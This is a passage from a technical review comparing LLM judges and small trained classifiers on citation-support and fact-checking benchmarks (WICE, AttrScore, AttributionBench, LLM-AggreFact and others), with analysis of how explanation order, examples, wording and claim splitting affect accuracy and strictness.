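| GPT-3.5, claims | 22 | 10 | 57–68 | 0–11 |
| GPT-4, claims | 18 | 59 | 8–19 | 4–15 |
| GPT-3.5, subclaims | 37 | 36 | 15–21 | 6–12 |
| GPT-4, subclaims | 41 | 51 | 0–6 | 2–8 |

GPT-3.5 accepted between 79 and 90 of the 100 claims, and most of the claims it accepted were not fully supported. This is probably because it treated partial support as full support, since more than half of WICE claims are partially supported. GPT-4 accepted far fewer claims and was 77% accurate, but a judge that rejected every claim would have scored between 67% and 78%.

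A sample of 100 items is enough to show that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 on both claims and subclaims. GPT-4 was probably worse than people on claims, although the human sample was small and drawn separately. The 11-point gap between GPT-4 and the classifier trained on WICE is less certain. Both labelled the same claims, so the comparison depends on the claims that only one of them got wrong. By an exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired results, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level only if they had at least five errors in common.

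The sample of subclaims is too small to separate GPT-4's accuracy from that of the trained classifier or of people. Kamoi and colleagues describe GPT-4 as stronger than their best trained classifier on subclaims, but it got only three more right (92 against 89). The first 100 subclaims also come from only about 33 claims, so they are not independent, and the true confidence intervals are probably wider than a calculation assuming independence would give.

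### AttrScore: answers from New Bing

Yue and colleagues built a test from the output of a real product, New Bing. They wrote new questions in 12 domains, put them to New Bing, and took the first sentence that answered each question, along with its cited source. If a sentence had several references or made separately cited statements, they treated each reference or statement as a separate example. They labelled all 242 examples themselves as attributable, extrapolatory or contradictory.

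They also simulated 4,000 examples from six question-answering datasets. Each attributable example combined a question with its correct answer and source passage. To create a contradiction, they replaced the answer or changed the matching words in the passage. For example, the correct answer to "Which apostle had a thorn in his side?" is Paul, but the altered passage names John. For extrapolatory examples, they substituted a passage that didn't contain the answer. They had GPT-4 label only 500 of the simulated examples because of its cost.

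The overall score below is micro-F1, which equals accuracy here. The other columns for New Bing give the F1 score for each label. ChatGPT is a version of GPT-3.5, and Flan-T5 and Vicuna are smaller models that the researchers trained on data from related tasks.

| | Attributable | Extrapolatory | Contradictory | New Bing overall | Simulated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 61.2 | 53.3 | 20.6 | 55.0 | 43.2 |
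| GPT-4, zero-shot | 87.3 | 89.6 | 45.0 | 85.1 | 55.6 |
| Flan-T5 (3B), trained | 77.7 | 80.0 | 44.4 | 75.2 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna (13B), trained | 69.4 | 79.9 | 37.7 | 72.1 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's overall score of 85.1 only slightly reflects its weakness on contradictions, because there were few of them. The score is a micro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels, weighted by how often the humans and the judge used each label. An average of 85.1 is possible only if "contradictory" made up about 5–10% of the labels, or roughly 12 to 24 examples. With equal weights, the average would be 74.0. The small number of examples also makes the contradiction score itself imprecise.

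Incorrect labels partly explain the low scores on simulated data. Of 50 simulated examples the researchers checked, 84% had the right label, so even a perfect judge might score only about 84. Label errors don't fully explain GPT-4's score of 55.6, though. Another possible cause is that the altered passages contain false statements, which would mislead a judge that relied on facts learned in training.

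Vicuna scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4 on the simulated data but 13 points lower on the answers from New Bing. Its training data included examples simulated in the same way from another question-answering dataset. Training on these artificial errors helped less with real answers.

New Bing ran on GPT-4, so in this test GPT-4 was judging text that a version of GPT-4 had written. Yue and colleagues warn that this could bias the result and against too much optimism about it. A model might, for instance, readily accept an inference it would have made itself. The test can't measure how large this effect was, because it contains no answers from other search engines.

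### AttributionBench: seven datasets in one format

In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined seven attribution datasets to compare methods more fairly. They reduced all labels to "attributable" and "not attributable", and selected examples so that each label made up half of every test set. They also took 13,322 training examples from four of the datasets, and kept the other three (HAGRID, BEGIN and AttrEval-GenSearch) for testing only, to see whether trained classifiers could handle unfamiliar data.

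The judges received the claim and its evidence, without the question or the rest of the answer. Adding these did not improve GPT-3.5's average score. When given the question, the model sometimes confused support with usefulness and rejected a supported claim because the claim didn't answer the question.

The table gives macro-F1 scores. The GPT scores are for zero-shot prompts that asked for an explanation. When the prompt didn't ask for one, GPT-4's average on the first four datasets was 67.2 instead of 73.3. The TRUE classifier is the 11-billion-parameter model used to compute many automatic citation scores, and it was tested here without further training. The last column shows a version of Flan-T5 trained on the AttrScore training data and then on AttributionBench.

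| Test set (items) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | TRUE classifier | Trained Flan-T5 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA (612) | 60.4 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 56.8 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (600) | 66.1 | 71.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| LFQA (168) | 73.4 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 90.5 |
| AttributedQA (230) | 78.9 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 82.5 |
| HAGRID (1,088) | 74.0 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 76.6 |
| BEGIN (436) | 77.6 | 77.5 | 86.4 | 90.8 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch (162) | 82.1 | 83.3 | 76.4 | 85.1 |

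GPT-4 was not generally better than entailment classifiers. The TRUE classifier, which had no training on AttributionBench, beat GPT-4 on four of the seven datasets, and the Flan-T5 trained on AttributionBench beat it on six. The training also helped on unfamiliar data, where Flan-T5 averaged 84.2 and GPT-4 averaged 78.9. Two other rows in the unfamiliar-data results are unreliable because they give identical figures for two small Flan-T5 models before and after training.

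AttrEval-GenSearch is a balanced selection from the New Bing examples. In Yue and colleagues' own test, GPT-4 scored about 10 points higher than the best trained classifier. With two labels, balanced classes and better training data for the classifiers, GPT-4 scored slightly lower than the best one.

The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 59.2 on ExpertQA and 82.2 on AttributedQA, a gap of 23 points, while the two models' scores on the same dataset never differed by more than 7. Half the claims in each set are unsupported, and from this one can calculate that GPT-4 wrongly accepted 53% of the unsupported claims in ExpertQA and 20% in AttributedQA.

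AttributedQA has short claims and short evidence, while ExpertQA has specialist questions written by experts in their fields. Difficulty may explain only part of the low scores on ExpertQA, because no method scored above 62, including classifiers trained on more than 4,000 ExpertQA examples. If training helps so little, the labels may depend partly on information missing from the input, such as other parts of the web page that the annotators saw.

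### LLM-AggreFact and the small trained checkers

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a larger benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which combined ten datasets, including WICE, ExpertQA and Liu and colleagues' annotations of search engines (under the name ClaimVerify). Its test set has about 13,000 items. Most of the claims come from language models, and none contains errors that researchers inserted.

The main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A judge that gives every claim the same label scores 50%, however common that label is.

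The same paper introduced MiniCheck, a family of small classifiers. The researchers used GPT-4 to create new training examples, by a method designed to teach the classifiers to combine information from several sentences:

1. GPT-3.5 divides a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences, which gives a supported example.
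4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out, which usually gives an unsupported example.

A second method starts from human-written documents. The two methods together produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI. The best of the classifiers, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters.

| | Average | WICE | ClaimVerify | ExpertQA | REVEAL | Cost of full test |
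|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | 68.5 | 65.2 | 57.2 | 84.7 | $4.75 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 59.2 | 87.8 | $107 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 58.8 | 83.8 | $165 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 59.0 | 86.2 | $0.24 |
| TRUE classifier | 61.0 | 55.3 | 59.5 | 55.6 | 87.2 | $7.39 |

MiniCheck-FT5 nearly matched GPT-4 on average at less than one four-hundredth of the cost. It scored 7 points higher than GPT-4 on ClaimVerify, which consists of search engine answers with citations, and 8 points lower on WICE. GPT-4 had written most of the new training examples, so the result does not show that training is better than prompting.

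The TRUE classifier did much worse here than on AttributionBench. It scored 87.2 on REVEAL but only 55.3 on meeting summaries, which is little better than guessing. Long source texts are a plausible cause, because the *TRUE* survey had found that such classifiers lose accuracy on them.

Splitting claims into subclaims barely helped GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact. When it checked each subclaim and accepted a claim only if all its subclaims passed, its average rose from 75.3 to 75.6 while the cost doubled. The WICE results suggest that judges may do better on subclaims, since GPT-4 was right on 92% of subclaims and only 77% of claims, but a claim usually has several subclaims, and an error on one can change the label of the whole claim. Rewriting sentences so that they made sense without their context had no effect on GPT-4's average.

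Newer checkers soon outperformed the original MiniCheck. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B ranked first in LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which adds an eleventh dataset and covers models up to about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model has seven billion parameters and was trained on synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger open model.

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a slightly higher score, 78.1, for a model with only one billion parameters, compared with 77.4 for MiniCheck-7B, 77.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75.9 for GPT-4o. The comparison favours this model because its training examples came from the benchmark's own development set. It could learn how each dataset's annotators separate supported from unsupported claims, while the prompted judges had only an instruction. The prompted models also date from 2024 or earlier.

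Small checkers are less reliable on claims that require arithmetic. Rao and colleagues converted school mathematics problems into claims that a reader can verify only by doing the arithmetic. ThinknCheck judged 52.2% of them correctly and MiniCheck-7B 51.3%, when guessing would give 50%. Extra training on scientific and arithmetic claims raised ThinknCheck's score to 61.0%. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) reports a simpler failure, in which MiniCheck-7B rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C when the document gave the temperature as 212°F.

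The evidence on scientific claims is contradictory, with two teams reporting very different results for MiniCheck-7B on the SciFact dataset. Rao and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 50.0, which is no better than giving every claim the same label. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report a macro-F1 of 89.8 on 89 SciFact claims. They had removed unclear statements, but that can hardly explain a gap of 40 points. A fault or difference in how one team ran the model seems more likely.

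### Reasoning models and other newer judges

Seo and colleagues tested MiniCheck-7B and 12 general-purpose models on items from 14 benchmarks. Eleven belong to LLM-AggreFact. The other three are SciFact; HoVer, in which a judge must connect facts from several documents; and CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data. The researchers corrected faulty labels and removed ambiguous items, leaving 1,590.

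The scores below are macro-F1. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model.

| | Overall | LLM-AggreFact items | HoVer | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, nine worked examples | 88.7 | 90.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, zero-shot | 86.0 | 88.1 | 82.9 | 79.4 |
| o1, zero-shot | 85.4 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 81.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 81.2 | 86.7 | 76.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 67.2 | 63.7 | 67.8 | 60.1 |

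MiniCheck-7B scored slightly higher than zero-shot o1 on the LLM-AggreFact items, but 8 points lower on HoVer and 22 points lower on CoverBench, where it did no better than an ordinary model of similar size. Seo and colleagues then trained a small checker, ClearCheck, partly on synthetic claims that required several steps of reasoning. ClearCheck scored 84.3 on HoVer, close to o1's zero-shot score, but only 67.9 on CoverBench.

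In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) compared general-purpose models, including GPT-5, with trained checkers on six datasets with two labels. They trained their own eight-billion-parameter model, InFi-Checker-Qwen, on documents paired with correct claims and with claims containing deliberate errors. The scores are again macro-F1.

| | ClaimVerify | ExpertQA | REVEAL | MeetingBank | Average of six |
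|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.3 | 68.3 | 86.9 | 76.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 93.2 | 86.3 | 84.8 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 83.3 | 79.6 | 92.2 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning model) | 87.7 | 75.9 | 93.7 | 87.6 | 85.9 |
| MiniCheck | 85.6 | 72.9 | 91.0 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| InFi-Checker-Qwen | 89.6 | 75.7 | 90.0 | 78.5 | 83.7 |

Newer models were clearly better judges than GPT-4o, but reasoning was not essential. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had the same average as o3 and was about a point behind GPT-5.

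GPT-4.1 scores 80.3 on ExpertQA, compared with 59.2 for GPT-4 in the 2024 benchmarks. This difference is weak evidence that newer models have largely solved the dataset, because MiniCheck's score also rose, from 59.0 in its original paper to 72.9 here. Much of the apparent progress may come from a different selection of items, a different metric or a newer version of MiniCheck, so comparisons within one table are safer.

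Small trained checkers no longer quite match the best prompted judges on average. In 2024, MiniCheck-FT5 scored within a point of GPT-4. But in Bai and colleagues' comparison, MiniCheck scores 4.5 points below GPT-5, and InFi-Checker-Qwen 2.2 points below. The small checkers are still competitive on ClaimVerify, the dataset closest to ordinary citation checking, and are weakest on long dialogues, tables and claims that need several steps of reasoning. GPT-5 and o3 both date from 2025, so the gap to the strongest models of late 2026 could be larger.

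The small checkers are still cheaper. Running Bai and colleagues' own benchmark of 519 claims cost $23.90 with GPT-5 and $4.40 with InFi-Checker-Qwen. This benchmark requires a judge to name the type of error, such as a wrong entity or a reversed cause and effect, and the prompted models did badly. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 49.1 across seven categories, compared with 92.3 for InFi-Checker-Qwen, which had the advantage of training on errors produced by the same method. When another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the errors, InFi-Checker-Qwen scored 81.5 and the best prompted judge scored 45.3. A judge that scores well with two labels may therefore be unable to identify what is wrong with a claim.

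### From benchmark scores to real citations

Balanced test sets make judges easy to compare, but real citations are rarely split evenly between supported and unsupported claims. On Stanford-GenSearch, which is based on Liu and colleagues' annotations, GPT-4 wrongly accepted 39% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 17% of supported ones. The table applies these error rates to 1,000 claims, first with the benchmark's even split and then with 90% supported, which is close to the citation precision Liu and colleagues measured for Bing Chat.

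| | 50% supported | 90% supported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims that the judge catches | 305 of 500 | 61 of 100 |
| Supported claims that it wrongly rejects | 85 of 500 | 153 of 900 |
| Share of its rejections that are correct | 78% | 29% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 81% |
| Support rate according to the judge | 61% | 79% |

When most claims are supported, the judge is more accurate, but most of the claims it flags as unsupported are actually supported. The judge overestimates a system's support rate when half its claims are supported and underestimates it when 90% are. At about 70%, the two types of error cancel out. This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, which may not hold for another system's claims, but it shows why a benchmark score can't be applied directly to a different mix of supported and unsupported claims.

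Benchmarks also tend to supply evidence that someone has already selected. On the full WICE test set, the classifier trained on ANLI and WICE reached 84.4% accuracy on claims when it received the supporting sentences, and 79.9% when a program had to find them in the article. Kamoi and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on whole articles, so those models' scores may overestimate how well they would check a claim against the full web page it links to.

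A judge may also have seen the test material during training. Language models learn from Wikipedia, the source of every WICE claim. Kamoi and colleagues point out that a model can't learn from this whether a particular article supports a claim, and they believe that many of the unsupported claims are true. Familiarity with a true claim could even lead a judge to accept it when the evidence doesn't support it. But a model that has learned the published labels can score well without reading the evidence. Yue and colleagues wrote new questions to keep their test out of training data, but they released the dataset in 2023, so this offers less protection with later models.

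Finally, errors in the human labels limit how finely a benchmark can rank judges. Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of their 1,749 items were mislabelled or ambiguous. Before they dealt with these items, MiniCheck-7B ranked second of the nine models they compared, ahead of o1. Afterwards, o1 ranked second and MiniCheck-7B fifth. The cleaning may favour prompted models, because the researchers re-examined only items where at least one of four language models disagreed with the human label. Errors that people and all four models shared would have stayed in the data.

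## Controlled comparisons of explanation order, examples and wording

Controlled comparisons test which parts of a prompt matter by changing only the prompt and keeping the model and test items the same. Comparing scores across benchmarks doesn't isolate the prompt's effect, because the models and claims vary too. Researchers have used controlled comparisons to study the order of label and explanation, worked examples, wording, and the division of claims into subclaims. Many of these changes affect how strict a judge is much more than how well it separates supported claims from unsupported ones.

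### Why order could matter

Since each token depends on those before it, a judge that writes its explanation first can use intermediate results when it reaches the label. For instance, to check that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, it can copy the two dates from the source, work out his age and compare it with the claim. If it writes the label first, it has to do all of this before its first word, and the explanation can only justify a label it has already given.

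Explaining first also risks letting a mistake in the explanation affect the label. Even in a label-first prompt, the explanations in any worked examples can influence the new label because they come before it.

### An early test of both orders

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared explanation-first prompts ("explain-then-predict"), label-first prompts ("predict-then-explain") and few-shot prompts without explanations. They tested four models on two question-answering tasks and one NLI task, with 250 items each. The NLI items came from e-SNLI, a dataset with human-written explanations. In one item, the premise describes a toddler followed by a woman in a wheelchair, and the hypothesis calls her his grandmother. The explanation for the item's neutral label is that the woman may not be his grandmother.

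The table gives accuracy on e-SNLI with 32 worked examples in the prompt. InstructGPT is GPT-3 with further training on instructions. Kamoi and colleagues later used text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, to divide claims.

| | No explanation | Explanation first | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B) | 44.0 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
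| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Explaining before giving the label lowered the accuracy of the three weaker models, by 15 points for InstructGPT, and helped only text-davinci-002. That model's e-SNLI score also varied widely with the examples in the prompt, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points over three random selections, so the e-SNLI result alone would be weak evidence. But the model also scored 5 to 6 points higher with the explanation first than with the label first on both question-answering tasks. Ye and Durrett could not explain why the models differed, because OpenAI had not described how it built text-davinci-002.

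They also checked the explanations themselves. An explanation is *factual* if it is true to the source text, and *consistent* if it implies the model's answer. In one inconsistent case, InstructGPT correctly stated that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then named Atzerodt as the older man.

The clearest results come from an artificial task that a program could score. The model receives statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", mixed with similar statements about other people, and must identify who hangs out with a student.

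| | Accuracy | Factual explanations | Consistent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT, label first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002, explanation first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002, label first | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

When the answer came first, the explanation matched the answer more often and the source less often. OPT and GPT-3 showed the same pattern on this task. This would be expected if the model writes the explanation to fit an answer it has already given. On the harder question-answering task, however, InstructGPT's explanations matched both the answer and the source less often when the answer came first.

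A consistent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct. On e-SNLI, 98.8% of InstructGPT's label-first explanations implied its label, but only 62.0% of the labels were correct. So for more than a third of all items, the model gave a wrong label and an explanation that implied it. Consistency also does not show how the model reached its label, because a person can judge only whether the label follows from the explanation.

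Checking explanations against the source is more useful. On the artificial task, Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers and chose the first one with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. Explanations can rarely be matched so exactly against real evidence, but they are easier to check when the judge cites numbered sentences, as in the WICE prompt.

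### AttributionBench with and without explanations

The largest comparison on citation data is Li and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the seven datasets in AttributionBench. They used two prompts that differed in a single instruction. One gave only the label options, and the other told the model to explain before giving its final label (chain-of-thought prompting). Neither prompt asked for the label before an explanation, so the test measures the effect of asking for an explanation, not of order alone.

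With explanations, GPT-4's average macro-F1 rose from 67.2 to 73.3 on the four datasets that Li and colleagues call in-distribution, but only from 78.0 to 78.9 on the three they call out-of-distribution. GPT-3.5's average rose from 66.2 to 69.7 on the first group and from 75.4 to 77.9 on the second. The terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" refer only to the trained classifiers' data, so they don't explain why the GPT models' gains differed between the groups.

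Each pair of figures in the table gives GPT-4's error rates without and then with an explanation, as percentages of all items. In half the items in each set, the evidence supports the claim.

| | False support | Missed support | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 32.8 → 26.3 | 8.0 → 13.9 | 40.8 → 40.2 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 33.2 → 19.5 | 3.5 → 8.5 | 36.7 → 28.0 |
| AttributedQA | 15.7 → 10.0 | 3.0 → 7.8 | 18.7 → 17.8 |
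| LFQA | 23.2 → 14.9 | 4.2 → 4.8 | 27.4 → 19.7 |
| BEGIN | 19.7 → 18.3 | 2.1 → 3.7 | 21.8 → 22.0 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 14.2 → 8.0 | 1.2 → 8.6 | 15.4 → 16.6 |
| HAGRID | 23.9 → 18.5 | 2.8 → 5.2 | 26.7 → 23.7 |

Explanations made both GPT-3.5 and the other judge stricter on all seven datasets. Both wrongly found support less often but missed real support more often. Whether total errors rose or fell depended on which change was larger.

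On the 600 items in Stanford-GenSearch, GPT-4 with explanations made about 82 fewer errors of false support (117 instead of 199) but 30 more of missed support (51 instead of 21), a net gain of 52 correct labels. On the 162 items in AttrEval-GenSearch, it made 10 fewer errors of false support but 12 more of missed support, so total errors rose from 25 to 27. On BEGIN, total errors rose from 95 to 96.

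### Stricter or more accurate?

A judge that accepts too many claims can reduce its errors on a balanced test simply by becoming stricter, even if it understands the evidence no better. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate the two effects. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, F is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A judge that guesses has a d′ of 0. If a judge only raises its threshold for acceptance, H and F both fall and d′ stays the same. This assumes that the judge's impressions of support follow normal distributions with equal spread for supported and unsupported claims, which is a simplification.

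On Stanford-GenSearch, GPT-4 without explanations accepted 93% of the supported claims and 66% of the unsupported ones, for a sensitivity (d′) of 1.1. With explanations, it accepted 83% and 39%, for a d′ of 1.2. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 72%. Greater strictness alone could account for most of that gain, because an ideal threshold would have given about 70% accuracy at the original sensitivity.

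| d′ for GPT-4 | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| AttributedQA | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| LFQA | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| BEGIN | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| HAGRID | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average | 1.6 | 1.5 |

GPT-4's sensitivity rose on two datasets and fell or barely changed on the other five. GPT-3.5's average sensitivity was 1.4 with both prompts. The individual figures are imprecise, especially for AttrEval-GenSearch, where GPT-4 without explanations missed support in only two cases, but there is no sign of a general improvement in telling supported from unsupported claims. A real benefit is most likely on LFQA, where false support fell by 8.3 points and missed support rose by only 0.6.

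A later experiment with GPT-4o fits this reading. In *InteGround*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell when several pieces of evidence together support a statement. For statements with known supporting evidence, they gave the model all of that evidence, all of it plus irrelevant material, only part of it, or a selection that lacked some or all of it. A short prompt asked directly for a label. Another asked the model to think step by step about what the statement required and what was missing. The table gives one average for the two conditions with sufficient evidence and another for the two with insufficient evidence.

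| | Accepts sufficient evidence | Rejects insufficient evidence | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 97.2 → 88.5 | 44.4 → 67.4 | 70.8 → 78.0 | 1.8 → 1.7 |
| WICE | 66.0 → 52.5 | 91.1 → 94.6 | 78.5 → 73.5 | 1.8 → 1.7 |
| HotpotQA | 83.8 → 79.9 | 83.5 → 86.0 | 83.7 → 83.0 | 2.0 → 1.9 |
| MuSiQue | 49.8 → 50.2 | 89.7 → 91.8 | 69.8 → 71.0 | 1.3 → 1.4 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped on EntailmentBank, where GPT-4o had accepted too many claims, and hurt on WICE, where it had already been too strict. Sensitivity hardly changed on any of the four datasets. The WICE items here are harder to accept than usual because Cheng and colleagues kept only those that need at least two evidence sentences.

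Two features of this experiment weaken it as a test of reasoning alone. The step-by-step prompt includes an instruction to look for missing information, which could make the model stricter even without written reasoning. Unusually strict judges also score better on EntailmentBank. For example, the evidence for the statement that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer includes the premise that a hemisphere is a kind of place. Without that premise, the evidence counts as incomplete, although most readers would still accept the statement.

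Whether a stricter judge is better also depends on how many claims are unsupported. The earlier example of 1,000 claims, 900 of them supported, used GPT-4's error rates on Stanford-GenSearch with explanations. The table adds the results without explanations.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims that it catches | 34 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| Supported claims that it wrongly rejects | 63 of 900 | 153 of 900 |
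| Accuracy | 87% | 81% |

Here the explanation lowers accuracy, although it raised it on the balanced test. At these error rates, the two prompts are equally accurate when about 73% of the claims are supported. A researcher who wants to flag bad citations for human review might still prefer the stricter judge, because it catches nearly twice as many.

### Worked examples

In Yue and colleagues' tests, adding three worked examples brought little or no overall improvement in scores, which were averaged over four prompts.

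| | New Bing: zero-shot | New Bing: few-shot | Simulated: zero-shot | Simulated: few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, overall | 55.0 | 53.3 | 43.2 | 39.2 |
| ChatGPT, contradictory | 20.6 | 26.8 | 17.9 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4, overall | 85.1 | 84.3 | 55.6 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4, contradictory | 45.0 | 53.3 | 23.2 | 31.3 |

The drop in GPT-4's score on the New Bing answers amounts to about two of the 242 items. Its gain on the simulated data is larger, about 22 of 500 items, though many labels in that set are wrong. Although the overall scores don't show it, both models became better at identifying contradictions on both test sets, by 6 to 10 points. An example may help most with the label that is hardest for a model, while reducing accuracy somewhat on the others. For example, ChatGPT's F1 for extrapolatory claims in the simulated data fell from 52.7 to 35.8.

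The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adding examples, because the answers in the examples put the label before the reason, while the zero-shot prompts leave the order open. If a model explained first in the zero-shot condition but copied the label-first format in the few-shot condition, losing the earlier explanation could have cancelled out some benefit from the examples.

It is unclear whether examples help newer models. In Seo and colleagues' test, giving the reasoning model o1 nine examples improved its overall performance but worsened it on CoverBench's tables and structured data. Examples probably help most when they resemble the claims the judge has to label.

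### Wording and stricter instructions

The wording of the instruction affected ChatGPT more than the examples did. The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy on the New Bing answers with each of Yue and colleagues' four prompts.

| | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution prompt | 45.1 | 51.4 |
| NLI prompt | 61.7 | 56.1 |
| Fact-checking prompt | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Summarisation prompt | 58.1 | 50.6 |

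Without examples, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 16.6 points, or about 40 of the 242 items. With examples, it shrank to 5.5 points. Examples may partly replace the instruction in defining the task, which would make the instruction's wording matter less. But on the simulated data, the gap barely narrowed, from 8.4 points to 7.4.

Yue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did better with the NLI and fact-checking prompts because its training included similar tasks. This is plausible, since the attribution prompt uses the unfamiliar label "extrapolatory". But the prompts also differ in length, definitions and the names they give the claim and the evidence, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. An appendix describes the attribution prompt as the best overall, but when ChatGPT was given no examples, that prompt was the worst of the four on both test sets. The results by prompt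 cover only ChatGPT and Alpaca, a smaller model, so they don't show whether GPT-4 was equally sensitive to the choice of prompt.

Li and colleagues tried to improve GPT-3.5 with increasingly detailed instructions, always asking for the explanation first. They began with the basic prompt and added one part at a time:

1. Break the claim and the evidence down into their components.
2. Check that the evidence directly and explicitly supports every component, and avoid reading too much into it.
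3. Consider the overall meaning, allow some inference, and don't be too strict if the wording is vague but the meaning can be inferred.

The last prompt still contained the strict rules, so the model had instructions both to demand explicit support and to tolerate vagueness. None of the additions raised the average score by much. They mainly reduced one type of error and increased the other, as asking for an explanation did. Instructions like these can therefore adjust a judge to a purpose, such as finding as many bad citations as possible, but they don't replace the ability to compare details.

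Much newer models can still be sensitive to wording. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) gave GPT-5 false scientific claims and the studies they cited, and compared a basic prompt with one that contained detailed fact-checking instructions. With full studies as evidence, GPT-5 labelled 32.5% of the claims as incorrect under the basic prompt and 74.6% under the detailed one. With selected passages, the figures were 42.5% and 69.1%. Every claim in the dataset was false, so the comparison doesn't show how many true claims the detailed prompt would have led GPT-5 to reject. The 42-point rise with full studies could therefore reflect better use of the evidence, greater strictness or both.

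### The question and the surrounding text

Li and colleagues added the question, the full response or both to GPT-3.5's input, but this did not help. Although their instructions told the model to base its judgement on the claim alone, it still sometimes confused support with usefulness. Including the full response also caused confusion about what to check.

Another approach is to rewrite the claim to make sense on its own, for instance by replacing "she" with a name. *MiniCheck* tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite claims using the preceding text. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. The rewriting didn't change GPT-4's average score as a judge, but it raised the cost of the full test by half. Seven trained checkers did no better with the rewritten claims, and most lost a little accuracy.

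Both results probably depend on how researchers select the evidence. Kamoi and colleagues also found that surrounding text didn't help their trained classifiers, and they point out that a cited article is usually about the same person or event as the claim. A judge can therefore guess correctly who "she" is. If a search program had chosen the evidence from the whole web, the article might be about someone else, and the missing context would matter more.

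### Dividing claims before judging them

A claim with several facts gives a judge more to compare than a claim with one. Kamoi and colleagues therefore tested their method for dividing claims, Claim-Split, as a step in automatic checking as well as in annotation. A trained classifier scores each subclaim between 0 and 1, and the harmonic mean of these scores becomes the score for the whole claim. In their example, a sentence about the Statue of Liberty has three subclaims with scores of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.80:

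3 ÷ (1/0.80 + 1/0.10 + 1/0.80) = 0.24

The ordinary average would be 0.57, which hides the unsupported part. The minimum would be 0.10, but Kamoi and colleagues found that using it made the result too sensitive to a single mistake by the classifier or the model that divided the claim.

The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A score of 50 is chance level. T5-Large and the larger T5-3B are the same kind of classifier, both trained on ANLI. For VitaminC and PAWS, they used only the 500 longest claims.

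| | T5-Large: whole claim | T5-Large: divided | T5-3B: whole claim | T5-3B: divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WICE | 79.2 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| VitaminC | 80.2 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| PAWS | 83.7 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| FRANK (summaries) | 86.7 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

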